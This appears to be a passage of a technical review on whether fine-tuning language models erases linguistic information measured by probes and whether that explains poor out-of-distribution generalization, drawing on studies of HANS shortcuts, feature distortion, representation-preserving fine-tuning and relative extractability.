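| Cross-topic loss and generalization gap | +0.33 | +0.06 to +0.82 |
| In-topic loss and generalization gap | −0.42 | −0.79 to +0.32 |
| Cross-topic loss and cross-topic F1 | +0.07 | −0.10 to +0.24 |

If losing linguistic information hurt performance on new topics, models that lost more would have larger gaps and lower cross-topic F1. The correlation between loss and gap is +0.33, which is in the expected direction. But the correlation between loss and cross-topic F1 is close to zero, and BART, which did best on new topics by more than five points, lost more than average.

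The negative correlation for in-topic fine-tuning is mainly due to ALBERT, which had the largest loss and the smallest gap. Its gap was small because it did poorly in both setups, not because it generalized well. Without ALBERT, the correlation changes from −0.42 to +0.32. The in-topic loss is also less relevant to the question, because it comes from models that never had to classify arguments on unfamiliar topics.

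Five models are too few to show whether larger probing losses go with worse performance on unfamiliar data. A correlation between five pairs of numbers has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of +0.33 runs from about −0.78 to +0.94, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The correlations also depend on small choices in the analysis. Using RoBERTa's individual entries instead of its published averages changes the first two to +0.40 and −0.25. Dividing each loss by the model's starting score changes them to +0.49 and −0.20.

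The five models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and pretraining task, all of which could affect both the probing loss and the gap. RoBERTa, for example, had ten times as much pretraining text as BERT. Waldis and colleagues make no causal claims about such differences, because testing them would require pretraining many new models.

An average over three properties might also hide the ones that matter for a task. In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) probed models that process molecules written as strings of characters. They looked for information about 78 molecular structures before and after fine-tuning the models to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water or fat. Information about the structures that chemical theory links to solubility changed more than information about the others. The study does not address whether these changes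 predict performance on unfamiliar molecules. But if language models behave similarly, two models with the same average loss could have lost very different information.

The scores from before fine-tuning also weaken the idea that probing losses cause the gap between familiar and new topics. Linear stance classifiers on the five frozen pretrained models already had an average gap of 13.0 points, compared with 10.0 after fine-tuning. Most of the difficulty with new topics therefore did not require any loss of linguistic information during fine-tuning. Losses could still have kept the gap from shrinking further, particularly in DeBERTa and RoBERTa, where it grew by 0.2 and 1.7 points.

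A comparison of two larger models suggests the same thing. Waldis and colleagues probed the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its instruction-tuned chat version for the three linguistic properties, and the scores differed by at most 2.4 points. Yet linear stance classifiers had a gap of 22.6 points on Llama-2 and 24.0 on the chat version, both much larger than the gaps of the fine-tuned smaller models. A large gap can evidently occur without a large probing loss, although one pair of models is weak evidence of how the two are usually related.

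### One hundred fine-tuning runs of the same model

A cleaner test would compare many fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, so that architecture and pretraining could not explain the differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) created such a set in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

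The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 models, in per cent. Guessing would give 50% on both HANS tests.

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| HANS, all examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5 | 55 |
| HANS, swapped subject and object | 0 | 66 |

On MNLI, the models were equally accurate and gave mostly the same answers. Any two agreed on 93.1% of examples on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815. On HANS, accuracy varied mostly on examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, and was fairly consistent on the other kinds. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well.

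These models would allow a much more precise estimate of the relationship. All started from the same checkpoint, so they share one baseline score, and differences in probing loss can come only from fine-tuning and from noise in the probes. They were also fine-tuned for the same number of updates. With 100 runs, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.49, which excludes zero. The weights are public, but no study appears to have refitted linguistic probes on all 100 models and compared the results with their HANS scores.

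Later studies of the same models looked for other differences between the runs. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, mixed the weights of two fine-tuned models *A* and *B* in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and α runs from 0 to 1. If the mixtures predict MNLI labels about as well as the original models, the two models lie in the same "basin", a region of weights with low prediction error. If the error rises at intermediate values of α, a barrier separates them.

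Models that did well on the word-overlap examples in HANS had no large barriers between them, and neither did models that did badly. Barriers tended to separate the good models from the bad ones. Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into two clusters using only the barriers on MNLI data, and cluster membership predicted HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of each model's solution did. They found similar clusters among models fine-tuned on QQP, which differed in how well they judged questions with rearranged words.

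The clusters also show that a model can generalize well in one way and poorly in another. Models in the smaller MNLI cluster relied on word overlap, as if sentences were unordered sets of words. But they tended to do better on the HANS examples that test the constituent shortcut, a shortcut that requires some awareness of phrase structure. A probing loss that predicted good performance on one part of HANS might therefore predict bad performance on another.

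Linguistic probes could help explain why the clusters behave differently. Probes for word order should do worse on the word-overlap cluster if its models had lost that information, but about equally well on both clusters if they had not. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) comes closer to this test by comparing the models' internal representations, using CKA and a method that joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. It found that the two groups differ mainly in their later layers. These methods can locate a difference but can't show whether it concerns word order, some other linguistic property or the output format.

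Even a strong correlation across the 100 runs would not establish that probing losses cause failures on HANS, because a shortcut could cause both. Suppose a run comes to rely on word overlap early in training. Word order then contributes little to its predictions, so further updates might make word order harder for a probe to detect without changing those predictions. The run would fail on HANS because it relies on word overlap, and the probing loss would be another result of that reliance.

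### Fine-tuning BERT against shortcuts

Mendelson and Belinkov also compared models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Besides probing for shortcuts, they tested whether training methods that discourage shortcuts preserve more linguistic information. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way and with eight such methods, using five random seeds for each, then trained linear probes on the CLS vector for nine properties of single sentences.

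The table gives compression for six of these properties. Higher compression means a probe can learn the property more easily. The last column is the average over the eight methods.

| Property | Pretrained BERT | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped neighbouring words | 2.41 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Tense | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 2.82 | 2.41 | 2.47 |
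| Number of the subject | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Number of the object | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered compression for almost every property, and methods that discourage shortcuts recovered only a little of the loss. For swapped words, they recovered 0.06 of the 0.80 that BERT had lost, about 8%. Yet they raised average accuracy from 38.9% to about 66% on the HANS examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Differences in how much word-order information was lost therefore probably do not explain most of the improvement.

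They may still account for some of it. Average compression was slightly higher with the special methods for every property in the table. Mendelson and Belinkov describe the differences as generally within one standard deviation, but the differences for subject number and object number are larger. They report only averages over the eight methods, so readers cannot tell whether the methods that preserved more linguistic information did better on HANS.

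The probes may also have missed information that the models used. After fine-tuning against shortcuts, a probe on the CLS vector detected swapped words only 51.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Yet these models rejected many false HANS examples that contained the same words in a different order. They may have compared the word order of the two sentences in earlier layers or in other tokens' vectors, and passed only the result to CLS. A probe that reads a single sentence from CLS would then miss the word-order information.

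Higher probe scores for shortcuts mostly went with better generalization. For seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, Mendelson and Belinkov correlated how easily a probe could extract the shortcut with how much each method improved performance on data where the shortcut fails. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception, −0.26, was for negation words in MNLI, where some methods made the shortcut easier to extract without improving performance.

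Each of these correlations covers only six to eight methods, so they have the same weakness as the correlations across Waldis and colleagues' five models. In a more controlled experiment, Mendelson and Belinkov increased γ, which makes one of the methods discourage shortcuts more strongly, and the shortcuts became easier to read. This supports the pattern only for readability. Neither the correlations nor the experiment shows that making a shortcut more readable would improve generalization, because the training method affects both readability and generalization and also changes how the model uses what it represents.

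### The length of training as a common cause

The amount of fine-tuning may affect both probing loss and generalization, though not necessarily as the lost-information explanation predicts. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that additional updates on MNLI made word order harder for probes to detect in BERT. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that, in BERT models of five sizes, reliance on word overlap (measured on HANS) generally fell as fine-tuning continued. The larger models relied on overlap much less than the smaller ones.

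These results suggest that checkpoints from late in training could have larger probing losses and still do better on HANS. A study that pooled checkpoints from different stages might then find that larger losses go with better generalization, even if losing information did some harm. But the evidence comes from separate experiments, and nobody seems to have measured both probing losses and HANS performance on the same checkpoints.

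Longer training does not always help either. The 2022 study found exceptions, including some runs of RoBERTa and of a large ELECTRA model that already relied less on overlap early in training. Among the QQP models that Juneja and colleagues followed, some poorly generalizing ones near the edge of their cluster moved toward the better cluster late in training, while those near the centre became more firmly part of their own. Separating these influences would require comparing runs with the same number of updates and similar in-distribution accuracy at several points in training.

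### Drift and failure in models of code

A larger study found a link between representations and failures on unfamiliar data, but it measured something other than probing loss. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on seven programming tasks, such as finding defects and searching for code. They then tested the models on programs that differed from the training data in one respect, such as variable names, syntactic structure, author or age.

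Shi and colleagues use "drift" mostly for the difference between how a fine-tuned model represents familiar and unfamiliar programs, not for how much fine-tuning changes the model. A model could change greatly during fine-tuning and still represent both kinds of program alike, or change little and represent them very differently.

Their main measure, alignment, is the average cosine similarity between matching representations:

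alignment = (1/*n*) Σ cos(μᵢ, μ′ᵢ)

where μᵢ represents item *i* in the familiar data, μ′ᵢ represents its counterpart in the unfamiliar data, and *n* is the number of pairs. Average alignment was 0.940 in the 60 settings where every performance score fell on unfamiliar data, and 0.982 in the other 44. The effective number of dimensions that the representations used also fell more in the first group.

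Some of this difference may come from how Shi and colleagues matched the data. When they altered names or syntax, they could usually compare a program with its altered version. Changes of author or age gave them no such pairs, so they compared the average representations of whole classes. Averages tend to be more alike than individual programs, so this method could have raised the alignment for changes of author or age, which rarely caused a clear drop in performance.

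The link also varied with the task. In code search, the model ranks programs by how similar their representations are to the query's, so a change in representations directly affects the result. In settings where performance dropped, alignment was only 0.876 for code search but 0.977 for tasks that generate code, which is close to the average for settings without a drop. For classification, changes in syntax lowered accuracy on one Python dataset by 13 to 16 points, yet methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, several of which used the models' representations, did only slightly better than guessing on these changes.

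Shi and colleagues compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT in only two settings. In Python code search with altered names, alignment, or how similarly the model represented the original and altered programs, fell at the last layer from about 0.975 before fine-tuning to 0.917 after it, and performance on the altered programs dropped sharply. In the other setting, where the unfamiliar programs came from a different period, performance held up and fine-tuning hardly changed alignment.

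One possible explanation is that fine-tuning for code search made CodeBERT more sensitive to variable names, which help match a program to its description. The model would then fail when the names changed, even if it still represented the program's syntax. Measuring alignment cannot distinguish this from a loss of syntactic information, because either could make the altered program's representation less like the original's. Refitting syntax probes on both versions of CodeBERT could help tell the two explanations apart.

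## Does preserving pretrained representations improve generalization?

Limiting how much fine-tuning changes a language model often improves its performance on unfamiliar data, but the gains are usually a few points and sometimes close to zero. The main studies did not test whether the better models had kept more information about parts of speech or syntax, so they do not show that retained linguistic information caused the gains. Work on a very simple model shows that fine-tuning can also harm generalization without removing anything from the representations of unfamiliar inputs.

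### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a network with only two layers, both linear. It computes

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*

where *x* is the input, the matrix *B* turns it into a smaller set of features, and the output layer *v* combines the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies *B*, while *v* starts at zero or at random values. Full fine-tuning updates both. The alternative is to freeze *B* and train only *v*, which Kumar and colleagues call linear probing, although here the linear layer predicts the task's own labels and not a linguistic property.

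Let *X* be a table with one training input per row, and *Y* the correct outputs. The gradient of the squared training error with respect to *B* determines how fine-tuning changes the features:

∇ = 2*v*(*XB*ᵀ*v* − *Y*)ᵀ*X*

If a direction *u* is orthogonal to every training input, then *Xu* = 0, so ∇*u* = 0 and the features *Bu* never change. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along the directions that the training data cover. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it makes errors on inputs in other directions, whose features have not changed.

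For example, suppose each input has two numbers and the correct output is 15*x*₁ + 15*x*₂. Pretraining has produced one feature, 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, which only needs rescaling. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with output 15. The table shows where training ends if the output weight starts at zero and the steps are very small.

| Training | Feature | Output weight | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
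|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ | 3.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Whole model | 5*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Output layer, then whole model | 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ | 3.75 | 15 | 15 |

In full fine-tuning, the squares of the output weight and the feature's first coefficient grow by the same amount. The weight rises from 0 to 3 and the coefficient from 4 to 5, so both squares grow by 9. Training then stops because the prediction for (1, 0) is correct. The second coefficient is still 4, so the prediction for (0, 1) is 12 instead of 15. Stopping earlier would not help, because this prediction rises from 0 to 12 during training.

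Training the output layer first avoids the error. Once the weight reaches 3.75, the model fits the training data, so fine-tuning the whole model does not change the feature. In real networks, some training error remains after the first stage, but the features should still change less than they would with an untrained output layer.

Kumar and colleagues proved a lower limit on the OOD error of full fine-tuning that holds throughout training. They also proved that frozen features do much better OOD as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. These results depend on several assumptions:

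- Both layers are linear, and training reduces the squared error in infinitely small steps.
- The pretrained features are good, meaning close to a set of features that works for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.
- The shift is large, in the sense that OOD inputs include directions that the training data do not cover.
- The output layer starts far from its best value, as it usually does with zero or random weights.
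- The pretrained features depend partly on directions that the training data cover and partly on others.

When the pretrained features have errors, full fine-tuning does better in distribution than freezing the features because it can correct those errors. The proof that training the output layer first prevents out-of-distribution errors applies only when the features are perfect, and in that case freezing them would already be enough.

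This mechanism is different from a loss of information. In the example, fine-tuning leaves the feature of (0, 1) unchanged, so a probe refitted on such inputs would perform as well as before. The same could happen in BERT, because in Merchant and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning changed its representations of Wikipedia sentences much less than its representations of task data.

### Results on images

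Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten OOD image datasets. For one of them, they trained models to recognize objects in sketches, then tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | In distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer, then whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 |

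Frozen features beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD datasets. The average advantage is 6.9 points, but three datasets account for most of it. The median advantage, calculated from the published scores, is 4.5 points. Full fine-tuning remained worse on average even when the researchers used the OOD test data to choose its learning rate and stopping point.

The exceptions fit the theory. Full fine-tuning outperformed frozen features on the two datasets that closely replicate the training data, scoring 92.3% against 82.7% on one of them. It also did better when the pretrained model was weaker. With features from an older pretraining method, it scored 71% OOD on a set of animal photographs, compared with 66% for frozen features.

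Kumar and colleagues used the same photographs, with better features, to measure how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The features of unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas features in uncovered directions do not move at all in the linear model. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

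The assumptions are doubtful for BERT. Its CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, so a classifier that uses only this vector does not start with good features. HANS sentences also use ordinary words in familiar kinds of sentence pairs, so it is unclear whether they involve directions that MNLI does not cover.

Stance detection gave the opposite result to most of the image tests. Judging by the scores Waldis and colleagues published, fine-tuned models did better on unfamiliar topics than linear classifiers on the frozen models, by about ten points or more on average, even though fine-tuning lowered the scores of linguistic probes.

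### Training the output layer first on language tasks

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports more encouraging results for the two-stage method. Training the output layer first generally changed a language model's features less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and gave better OOD performance. It also gave higher in-distribution accuracy than LoRA. These results cover task performance and the size of the feature changes, so they don't show which information the smaller changes preserved.

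Niu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the method on question answering in *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA*. They trained RoBERTa and BART on one of three datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA or CausalQA) and tested them on the other two. CausalQA asks about causes and effects, often in texts about companies. They also tried adding prompts to each example, such as a hint that the answer to a "why" question may follow a word like "because". The table gives the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning, in points, calculated from their scores for the six combinations of training and test data.

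| Model | Output layer first | Prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +0.66 | +1.54 | +2.54 |
| BART | +1.36 | +2.17 | +2.60 |

Training the output layer first helped less than prompts did. Most of BART's average gain came from a 6.3-point gain in transfer from SQuAD to CausalQA. Without that case, the average gain is 0.37 points, and BART did slightly worse in transfer from SQuAD to NewsQA. RoBERTa gained less than half a point in four of the six cases.

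Niu and colleagues extend the proof about distorted features to prompts, but they treat a prompt attached to a text as a vector added to the input, which poorly describes how a transformer processes extra words. The combined method's larger gains are weak evidence that preserving pretrained representations improves generalization, because they ran no linguistic probes and the prompts supply new information about where to look for an answer.

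### Keeping the weights near their pretrained values

The shortcut tests offer a better reason to preserve something from pretraining, because a model can avoid a shortcut before fine-tuning and adopt it afterward. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues showed this with a large version of RoBERTa in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021). To test the model without fine-tuning, they placed a hidden word between two sentences and compared the probabilities that it was "yes", "maybe" or "no", which stood for the labels of the inference task.

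They then fine-tuned it on up to 512 examples per label. In one version, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α*L* + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where *L* is the ordinary task loss, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α balances the two terms. The balance shifted toward the task loss during training.

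Each cell in the table gives the score on ordinary test data, then the score on a harder set where word overlap is misleading. The harder sets are HANS for MNLI, PAWS for QQP, and the Scramble Test for SNLI, another inference dataset. Scores are accuracy in per cent, or F1 for QQP.

| Training | MNLI / HANS | QQP / PAWS | SNLI / Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 / 62.6 | 35.4 / 51.8 | 49.7 / 64.7 |
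| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 / 54.8 | 82.1 / 29.6 | 88.1 / 50.1 |
| With the weight penalty | 82.7 / 60.2 | 81.5 / 37.1 | 87.6 / 55.4 |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 / 61.6 | 78.6 / 35.6 | 84.5 / 45.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better at the tasks but worse on all three harder sets. The penalty recovered about 69% of the loss on HANS and about a third of the loss on the other two, but it lowered scores on ordinary data by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Freezing the lowest 18 of the model's 24 layers was a worse compromise. It raised the HANS score slightly more than the penalty did, but it lowered MNLI accuracy by 7.8 points and the Scramble score to below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

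Utama and colleagues describe the problem as the destruction of useful knowledge from pretraining. But they ran no linguistic probes, and the penalty may have worked in another way. Learning to rely on word overlap requires changes to the weights, and the penalty discourages such changes whether or not they would erase any syntax. The models trained with and without the penalty may have had the same syntactic information, and the one trained with it may have used that information more.

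Utama and colleagues attribute the adoption of the shortcut to the number of training examples, not the number of steps, because the pattern stayed the same when they varied the number of epochs. Mehrafarin and colleagues reached roughly the opposite conclusion about probing losses in BERT. This contrast suggests that shortcut use and probing losses have different causes, but only weakly, because the two studies used different models and very different amounts of data.

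### Representational collapse

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "representational collapse" for the damage that preservation methods try to prevent. Collapse occurs when fine-tuning degrades pretrained representations that would have been useful for many tasks. The researchers point out that representational drift cannot measure collapse, since vectors can move without becoming less useful.

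Their method, R3F, adds a small amount of random noise *z* to the model's input vectors and penalizes any resulting change in its predictions:

loss = *L* + λ KLₛ(*g*(*f*(*x*)) ‖ *g*(*f*(*x* + *z*)))

Here *f* computes the representation, *g* is the output layer, and KLₛ measures how much two sets of label probabilities differ. The formula does not include the pretrained model, but the penalty encourages smooth predictions, and Aghajanyan and colleagues argue from an approximation that this discourages unnecessary changes to the representations. A variant called R4F also limits how strongly the output layer can amplify changes in the representation.

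"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" tests for collapse by fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, freezing it, and training a linear layer on its representations for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F, two variants of the paper's method, gave the best result on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. The paper also fine-tunes one model on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn and checks after each stage how well a linear layer can still predict sentiment. Performance fell with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with the paper's method.

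These classifiers are probes in a broad sense, but they predict task labels rather than parts of speech or syntactic relations. A representation could support several of these tasks through shortcuts such as word overlap, which helps with both paraphrases and entailment. The first test also compares fine-tuning methods only with one another, so it does not show how much each one lost relative to pretrained RoBERTa.

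Aghajanyan and colleagues tested generalization by fine-tuning a multilingual model on English inference examples and evaluating it in 15 languages. Their method, R4F, raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 81.4%. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points both in English and on average across the other 14 languages, so the gap between them stayed the same and transfer from English did not noticeably improve. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

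*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) proposes a more direct penalty, which keeps representations close to their pretrained values but allows a kind of change chosen in advance. This can include changes that a refitted probe could undo. The method improved fine-tuning and did better on Aghajanyan and colleagues' tests of reuse. The paper also notes that resetting the top layers before fine-tuning can improve performance, which suggests that preserving those layers may not be desirable.

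### Self-distillation and forgotten facts

More recent work on generative models has concentrated on facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 facts already stored in the models and 8,000 new ones. They then tested the models on other stored facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. In the smallest model, accuracy on this test peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained no new facts.

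Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy, the "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with the loss

loss = *L* + λ KL(teacher ‖ model)

where the second term penalizes predictions that differ from the teacher's. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers instead, the drop was also small, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

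Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well here than it had against shortcuts. With weight penalties, weight decay or LoRA, final accuracy on the old facts was 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to how similar the representations of their subjects are. For example, learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece too. A penalty on predictions acts directly on such errors, while a penalty on the size of weight changes doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

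They tested this account by varying the names of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on the old facts fell by 10.3 points when the names resembled those of real cities, by 2.1 points when they were random identifiers, and by amounts in between for two intermediate kinds of name. Representational drift followed a similar pattern. At a middle layer, the cosine similarity between old and new representations of known places fell by about 11% with city-like names and about 5% with random identifiers. Self-distillation kept this drop near 5% even with city-like names.

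Of the language studies described here, this one gives the best evidence that limiting harmful drift preserves something useful. But it measures whether a model can still answer familiar kinds of question, not how well it handles unfamiliar data. Kaplan and colleagues describe only one linear probe, which tested whether a name's representation in the base model resembled that of a city. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may have impaired recall of the facts without erasing them.

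*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an out-of-distribution benefit in generative models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. Its method limits the rotation of the directions in which each pretrained weight matrix has its strongest effect and leaves the other directions free to change. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this gave a better balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks and preserved the pretrained representations better. However, mathematical reasoning is very different from syntax, and the preservation of representations does not measure what a linguistic probe could recover.

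### Giving more weight to fragile examples

A method can also keep a model closer to its pretrained state without penalizing change. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked training examples by how much a model distorts the distances between each example and its neighbours from the first layer to the last, then gave the most distorted examples more weight in fine-tuning. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2, using CKA at the last layer to measure similarity to the pretrained model.

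| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, weighted | CKA, ordinary | CKA, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 74.7% | 77.1% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| SST-2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

On RTE, CKA at the last layer rose only from 0.346 to 0.348. On the two tasks in the table, the weighted models were closer to the pretrained one and no less accurate, though how much closer varied greatly.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the weighting on AdvGLUE, a set of deliberately misleading examples. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.2% on sentiment, from 35.5% to 40.8% on RTE and from 44.2% to 48.0% on QNLI. But these scores come from RoBERTa, and both sides of the comparison used another robust fine-tuning method, so the scores cannot show that the models with less drift were the ones that became more robust.

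Some of the robustness results are hard to interpret as improvements. When Cheng and colleagues removed the verbs from CoLA sentences, the weighting raised BERT's robustness score from 0.05 to 0.22. But a sentence without its verb is usually unacceptable, so a model that judges acceptability should react strongly to the removal. They ran no linguistic probes that could show whether the weighted model had become better or worse at detecting syntax.

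### Could retained linguistic information explain the gains?

A method that limits drift could improve OOD performance by preserving syntax, but also by stopping the model from learning a shortcut, keeping its output layer suited to unfamiliar inputs or reducing overfitting. Mendelson and Belinkov's results suggest that preserving syntax is not always necessary, because their methods greatly improved BERT's performance on HANS while restoring little of the lost word-order information.

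A more direct test would compare penalizing changes only in the directions that a linguistic probe uses with penalizing changes in the same number of other directions. Researchers would need to match the two models' accuracy on familiar data and refit the probes afterward. If only the first penalty improved performance on constructions that depend on the protected property, retained information would be a much more plausible cause. Even then, the protected directions might contain correlated non-linguistic information.

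The closest parallel is a chemistry study by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, which examined both out-of-distribution performance and the structure that can be read from representations. Their pretrained model grouped atoms by element and by number of bonded neighbours, properties that are basic to chemistry somewhat as parts of speech are basic to linguistics. They fine-tuned it to predict eight properties of molecules and tested it on molecules with extreme values. The table gives the average change in performance relative to a model trained from scratch.

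| Training | In distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +17.8% | +5.6% |
| Output layer only | −37% | +7.8% |
| Whole model, with the pretraining task | +17.3% | +17.1% |

Freezing the representations gave slightly better out-of-distribution results than full fine-tuning but much worse in-distribution results. Fine-tuning while continuing the pretraining task of predicting energies and forces avoided the poor in-distribution results and kept the groups of atoms distinct. A measure of overlap between the groups was 1.3 times as high as in the pretrained model, compared with 6.2 times after ordinary fine-tuning.

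The better OOD results could have come from the additional training data instead of the preserved structure. The pattern of drift also differed from what Kumar and colleagues predicted and found in images. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict one of the electronic properties, the representations of unfamiliar molecules moved further than those of familiar ones (6.54 compared with 3.75). Models may therefore perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs because the representations change too little in one model and too much in another, and a method that corrects one problem might not correct the other.

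## Can probing a model before fine-tuning predict how it will generalize?

In controlled experiments, probing a model before fine-tuning can predict how it will generalize. How easily a pretrained model picks up a property predicts whether the fine-tuned model will use that property instead of a shortcut. For facts, a linear probe's score predicts how well the model will extend a new set of labels to cases it was not trained on. These predictions compare properties or facts within one model. Predicting which of several models will do better on unfamiliar data is harder, and the best-known attempt predicted only in-distribution scores.

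The predictor here is *S*₀, the probe's score on the pretrained baseline, rather than the probing change *S*₁ − *S*₀. If the score for one property falls from 95 to 85 while the score for another stays at 60, the first property is still much easier to read despite its larger loss.

### A target feature and a competing shortcut

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT relies on word overlap on HANS although it also encodes who did what to whom. They hypothesized that which cue the model uses depends on how easy the better cue is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how often the training data contradict the shortcut.

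They call a feature that always determines the correct label the target feature, *t*. The shortcut, *s*, usually occurs together with it in the training data. They measured how easy each one is to extract by its description length (MDL), which is shorter for easier features, and took the ratio:

relative extractability = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. The evidence against the shortcut is the share of all training examples that have the shortcut but not the target.

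In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is agreement between the verb and its subject, and the shortcut is a singular noun just before the verb.

| Sentence | Target | Shortcut | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman | No | No | No |
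| The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman | No | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only sentences like the first two, both rules fit perfectly. Only sentences like the third show that the shortcut is wrong. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of such sentences from 0% to 50%.

They first tested the idea on a small recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. It kept making errors when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, even with a large share of contradicting examples. The description length of this harder target was 398 kilobits, about twice the length needed to send the 200,000 labels without a classifier. Classifiers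 trained on the small early blocks had overfitted, so the ratios in this experiment are better for ranking features than for measuring how far apart they are.

### How well relative extractability predicts the choice

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained models on 20 pairs of target and shortcut. The targets concerned agreement, words like "ever" that need a negative context, and missing objects, as in "I knew what he recognized yesterday". The shortcuts included sentence length, tense and particular words. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network that started from GloVe word vectors, which do not depend on context.

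One version of the analysis measured the least evidence a model needed to solve the task almost perfectly. This amount had a rank correlation with relative extractability of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, a Google model that both reads and generates text. Models generally needed less evidence when the target was easier to extract.

A later version of the paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models*, uses a simpler outcome, the F-score averaged over all amounts of evidence and all kinds of test sentence. The table shows this average's rank correlation with each description length and with their ratio.

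| Model | Target alone | Shortcut alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| GloVe network | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

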